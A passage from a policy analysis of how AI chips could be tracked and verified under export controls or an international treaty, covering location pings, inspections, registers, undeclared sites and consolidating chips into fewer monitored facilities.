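Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A circle of that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres, so the method could not identify the building that holds a chip. It could show that a chip is in Malaysia rather than Beijing, but might not distinguish a data centre in Singapore from one just across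 the border in Johor. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in this imprecision, since a state could show roughly where its chips were without revealing the exact site.

The landmark servers should be fairly cheap. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from 2024, estimated that setting up the system and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. At the IAEA's cost per field day, the same money would pay for roughly 70 days of inspections. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* reports that fewer than 500 servers would give good accuracy worldwide, though chips would need a firmware update.

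Extracting a chip's private key is a more promising way for a capable state to cheat than faking the delay. Its engineers could put the key in another device, leave that device in the declared building and take the chip elsewhere. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* suggests identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware rather than by a key. The method re-identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small-scale tests, but those tests are far from showing that it would work on millions of chips against a state trying to imitate them.

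Chips that are switched off do not reply, so Avellar and Grunewald expect the method to reveal little while chips are in transit or in storage. About four million of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were probably not yet running, so inspectors could not treat a missing reply as proof of cheating. They would also get no replies from a classified data centre with no outside network connection. In both cases, inspectors would have to check the chips in person.

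### CSET's comparison of methods

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen assessed these methods for export enforcement in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026. They required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. They rejected satellite positioning, inventory software, video inspections and inspections by post, in which the owner sends selected chips to the inspector.

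Avellar and Grunewald rate postal inspections, which are surprise requests to return chips, as highly effective, while CSET considers them insufficiently secure. Each view could be right in some cases, because a surprise request may catch an ordinary smuggler with a warehouse full of replicas but fail against a state that can fetch the real chip in time.

CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips pings and inspections would find per dollar. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more per dollar than pings in any of them. This strongly supports using pings first, at least under the simulation's assumptions. One likely reason is that the same landmark servers can check another million chips at little extra cost, whereas inspectors have to travel to each new site.

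CSET recommends combining the two, using pings to generate leads and inspections to investigate them. Companies would first choose their own method, and BIS could mandate one after a trial period. A single organisation would keep track of where each chip should be, even after several resales. An independent operator certified by BIS would run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the method's shortcomings. Export enforcement also has a lower standard of success than a treaty would. Feldgoise says it should aim to disrupt large smuggling rings and cannot prevent all smuggling. A system that catches four out of five smugglers could be excellent for export enforcement, but under a treaty the one it misses could supply the chips for a secret training run.

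Cost per chip found, the measure the simulations compare, also matters less in a treaty between rivals. If a state has extracted its chips' keys, even cheap pings will find none of the missing chips. The parties might then pay for inspections simply because the two methods fail for different reasons. They would also need an operator that both sides trusted, and China would not trust BIS or a company BIS had certified.

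### Location tracking in law and business

In late 2026, location pings were moving from proposals into use. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require safeguards against diversion of exported AI chips. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

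By 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress had not yet passed it. Even if it passes, the act might not lead to pings, because a March version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) would also accept periodic site audits as a safeguard. The Commerce Department would choose the method and have up to a year to impose it. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so owners could remove evidence beforehand.

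On 30 November, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. It tracks their locations by combining signal delays with data that the servers report about themselves (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

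Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia gave no start date. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company also plans on-site checks. Nvidia has therefore arrived at much the same combination as CSET, but for customers who need its goodwill. A hostile government could alter what the servers report and would have little reason to fear losing a discount or a delivery slot.

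China may not accept a system run by an American company. In July 2025 its cyber regulator questioned Nvidia about alleged location tracking and remote shutdown in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies building in backdoors or kill switches. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, the Act would not require a kill switch, and companies would keep the location data themselves and report only suspected diversion.

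Under a treaty, each side could run its own landmark servers near the other's data centres and examine the firmware that sends the replies. This would reduce the suspicion, but each government would have to let foreign equipment contact its chips, so chip tracking would still need political consent.

### Chips outside the register

A register that began with newly made chips would miss the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. The chipmakers' sales records would help to find them, and it would also help that ownership is concentrated. Epoch estimates that five companies owned 71 per cent of the world's capacity, which leaves nearly 6 million H100-equivalents with other owners. Scher and colleagues would look for those by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity monitoring, intelligence and tips from insiders. This could work well for cloud companies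 that publish accounts, but less well for a reseller that closed in 2024.

Smuggled chips are even harder to track because their owners have already hidden them once. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000, or about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

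This uncertainty would make it hard to check China's declaration of its stock. If China reported 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the figure would fall within Epoch's range, but the United States could not tell whether it was complete. The range spans about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough to fill 262 sites of 5,000 each. An amnesty that let Chinese companies declare smuggled chips without punishment would help, but not with chips that the government itself wanted to keep secret.

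China also makes its own AI chips. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was selling chips made with a 7-nanometre process in 2022 without the newest lithography machines, which print the circuits. It used older machines and exposed each layer several times, which raises costs and produces more faulty chips. The extra faulty chips would make it easier to hide good ones among the rejects.

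Tracking could still work if China admitted inspectors to its chip plants. A modern plant costs billions of dollars and needs hundreds of specialised machines, many from foreign suppliers, so it is much harder to hide than a data centre. Without access to the plants, outsiders could only estimate production. Even records from a cooperative country can mislead. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, so TSMC knew how many chips it had made but had a false name for the customer.

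Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location is also of little use unless inspectors know who is using the chip. End-use checks face the same problem. It would matter less under a treaty that held each state responsible for the chips on its territory, but inspectors would still need to check what the chips were running.

Finally, someone has to confirm that the chips are where the register lists them. A good register makes this easier because it lets inspectors draw a random sample from the whole country. If a state has registered 5 million chips and inspectors find every chip in a random sample of 3,000, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5,000 chips (0.1 per cent) are missing.

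But those 3,000 chips may be in many buildings. If the 5 million chips were spread evenly over 1,000 sites, the sample would probably include chips at about 950 of them. At most sites, inspectors would have to check only about three chips, but they would still have to travel to nearly every site. Pings could replace some of those trips if the inspectors trusted the keys.

### Finding sites that nobody declared

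If the calculation shows that chips are missing, inspectors still have to find them. Satellite images can reveal a new building with large cooling units, backup generators and its own electrical substation. The chips' heat is hard to eliminate, but a state could disguise it by putting them beside a steelworks or power station, which gives off far more.

Electricity records could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,000 American homes. That demand would stand out in a small town's accounts but not in an industrial district's. A government could also falsify the records or supply the site from its own generators. Inspectors might then look for purchases of transformers, cooling equipment and fast network switches, though such equipment has many other uses.

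People may be the hardest part of a secret project to control. If everyone who knew about a secret site had an independent 1 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a project with 200 people would have an 87 per cent chance of exposure that year. With 20 people, the chance would be 18 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and a state could lower it by threatening informants' families, but a smaller project would still be less likely to be exposed.

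At 1.2 kW per chip, the useful clues change with the size of the site roughly as follows:

| H100s | Power | Possible hiding place | Most useful clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 120 MW | A very large industrial complex | Satellite images, grid records, construction workers |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | A factory or warehouse | Supplier records, informants, missing chips |
| 100 | 0.12 MW | An office building | Informants, missing chips |
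| 16 | 0.02 MW | A workshop | Missing chips, if the register is accurate enough |

Belfield expects that nobody could hide a training project drawing 5 GW, while Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide 5,000 chips. The 5 GW project would draw about 800 times as much power as those chips, and most of the doubt concerns sites between these two sizes.

Epoch's map of large data centres, which covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by September 2026, shows some of what outsiders can find. Most of those sites draw tens or hundreds of megawatts, and their owners were not trying to hide them. Epoch had not searched everywhere, and intelligence agencies have better images and other sources. But a 6 MW site that a country was concealing would be much harder to find than anything on the map.

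Searching for buildings therefore works best for the largest projects. For a cluster of a few thousand chips, the best evidence may be that the chips are unaccounted for. Scher and Thiergart's preference for tracking chips is best supported at this size, provided the accounts are accurate to within a few thousand chips.

### Moving chips into fewer buildings

Inspectors' work would be easier if there were fewer sites. MIRI's draft treaty would require states to move chips into monitored facilities, a step Scher and colleagues call consolidation. Owners could keep up to 16 H100-equivalents elsewhere. A large existing hall could presumably become a monitored facility, so owners of small and medium-sized clusters would do most of the moving.

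Suppose 15 million H100-equivalents are spread over 3,000 sites of 5,000 each. Moving them into 300 sites of 50,000 each would cut routine visits by 90%. It would also make the random sample much more practical. If a state's 5 million registered chips were in 100 buildings, inspectors could check 3,000 chips by examining about 30 in each building.

The savings would be slightly smaller for the workload check, because a site with 50,000 chips can run more jobs than one with 5,000, and inspectors would need more equipment to monitor them. But fewer buildings would mean fewer entrances to guard and fewer places where a local manager might obstruct a visit. Scher and Thiergart add that if fewer countries hold the chips, fewer governments have to take part for the system to work.

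Consolidation would also make it easier to add new security hardware to AI chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could sit beside a chip and control which other chips it connects to. The processor would be inside an enclosure that destroys it if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Technicians could install these processors much faster in 300 halls than in thousands of server rooms.

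Owners would pay for this convenience. If 5,000 H100s normally earned $2 an hour each and a move took two weeks, their owner would lose about $3.4 million in rent, or about 2 per cent of what the chips cost. The empty building may be a greater loss. A 6 MW site would have cost $60 million to build, using the common rule of thumb of $10 million per megawatt, and its cooling and power systems might be more than ordinary servers need.

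The receiving sites would need space and electricity too. A hall for 50,000 H100s draws about 60 MW, and a new grid connection of that size can take years. The draft gives states only 120 days, so many owners would have to switch their chips off while they waited. A university with 32 H100s could either sell half of them or move them all to a shared site and send its research data there.

Some owners would also dislike having their chips beside a competitor's, or in a country whose government might seize them. Storing 50,000 chips in one building makes a fire or an attack more damaging. A state might accept these risks inside its own borders but refuse to send chips abroad, so consolidation would probably happen country by country.

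Neither consolidation nor a site register would work well for chips that move around, such as those in vehicles and weapons. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulties in regulating such devices in detail. Most would fall below MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents anyway, unless someone collected and connected them into a cluster.

### Three ways to combine the methods

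An agreement could begin with inspections, begin with chip tracking, or rely mainly on equipment that monitors sites continuously:

| Design | How inspectors decide where to go | What has to exist first | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections first | From each state's list of sites | Access and trained staff | Misses undeclared sites and needs more staff as sites multiply |
| Chip tracking first | From the register, random samples and chips that fail to reply | Production records, a stock declaration and secure keys | Misses chips that never entered the register |
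| Continuous monitoring first | From alarms and unexplained readings | Trusted equipment at every covered site | Covers only known sites and produces false alarms |

The inspection-first design is the quickest to start because it needs no new hardware. It would suit an agreement that two governments negotiated in a crisis, especially if it covered only a few dozen very large sites. It works less well as smaller sites become important. Inspectors might spend a year visiting 3,000 declared buildings and still miss that 10,000 chips were gone, because nobody had compared the number of chips counted with the number produced.

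Chip tracking deals with that problem directly. Pings could provide frequent checks on chips with suitable firmware, while inspectors visited warehouses, a random sample of chips and any chips that stopped responding. Avellar and Grunewald recommend combining pings and inspections in this way for exports, and think the methods could be ready in about a year. An international version would probably take longer, since rivals would have to agree on the servers, the firmware and access to chip plants. It would also require an initial round of inspections to count each state's old chips.

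Continuous monitoring is the only one of these designs that would show what the chips were doing between visits. A training run of two or three days could finish without any chip leaving its registered location, so neither pings nor a perfect register would reveal it. The cost depends on how many sites need the equipment, so consolidating chips into fewer sites would make this design much more practical. Inspectors would still need chip records to find sites where nobody had installed the equipment.

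It would probably be best to inspect the largest sites first, then build the register from the inspectors' findings and factory records, and then install monitoring equipment as owners move smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues would also introduce their treaty in stages. New chips should go straight into the register during this period, because every month of delay adds to the number of chips that someone has to find later.

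A rule about chips would still need a list of buildings, and it would become more like a rule about buildings if large clusters were consolidated. Once every large cluster had to be in one of a few hundred approved halls, inspectors could treat any other hall full of AI chips as a violation. They would not need to enter a bank's data centre unless chip records, electricity use or an informant suggested that something was wrong.

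The choice between a chip rule and a building rule would matter most where records were poor. If a state made its own chips and kept inspectors out of its factories, other states could not calculate how many chips were missing. They would have to search for large buildings and heavy electricity use, and might miss small sites. A building rule would also be useful if developers learned to train powerful models on gaming GPUs or other unregistered hardware. If the factories were open to inspectors and most older chips were accounted for, a chip rule would let inspectors skip most buildings.
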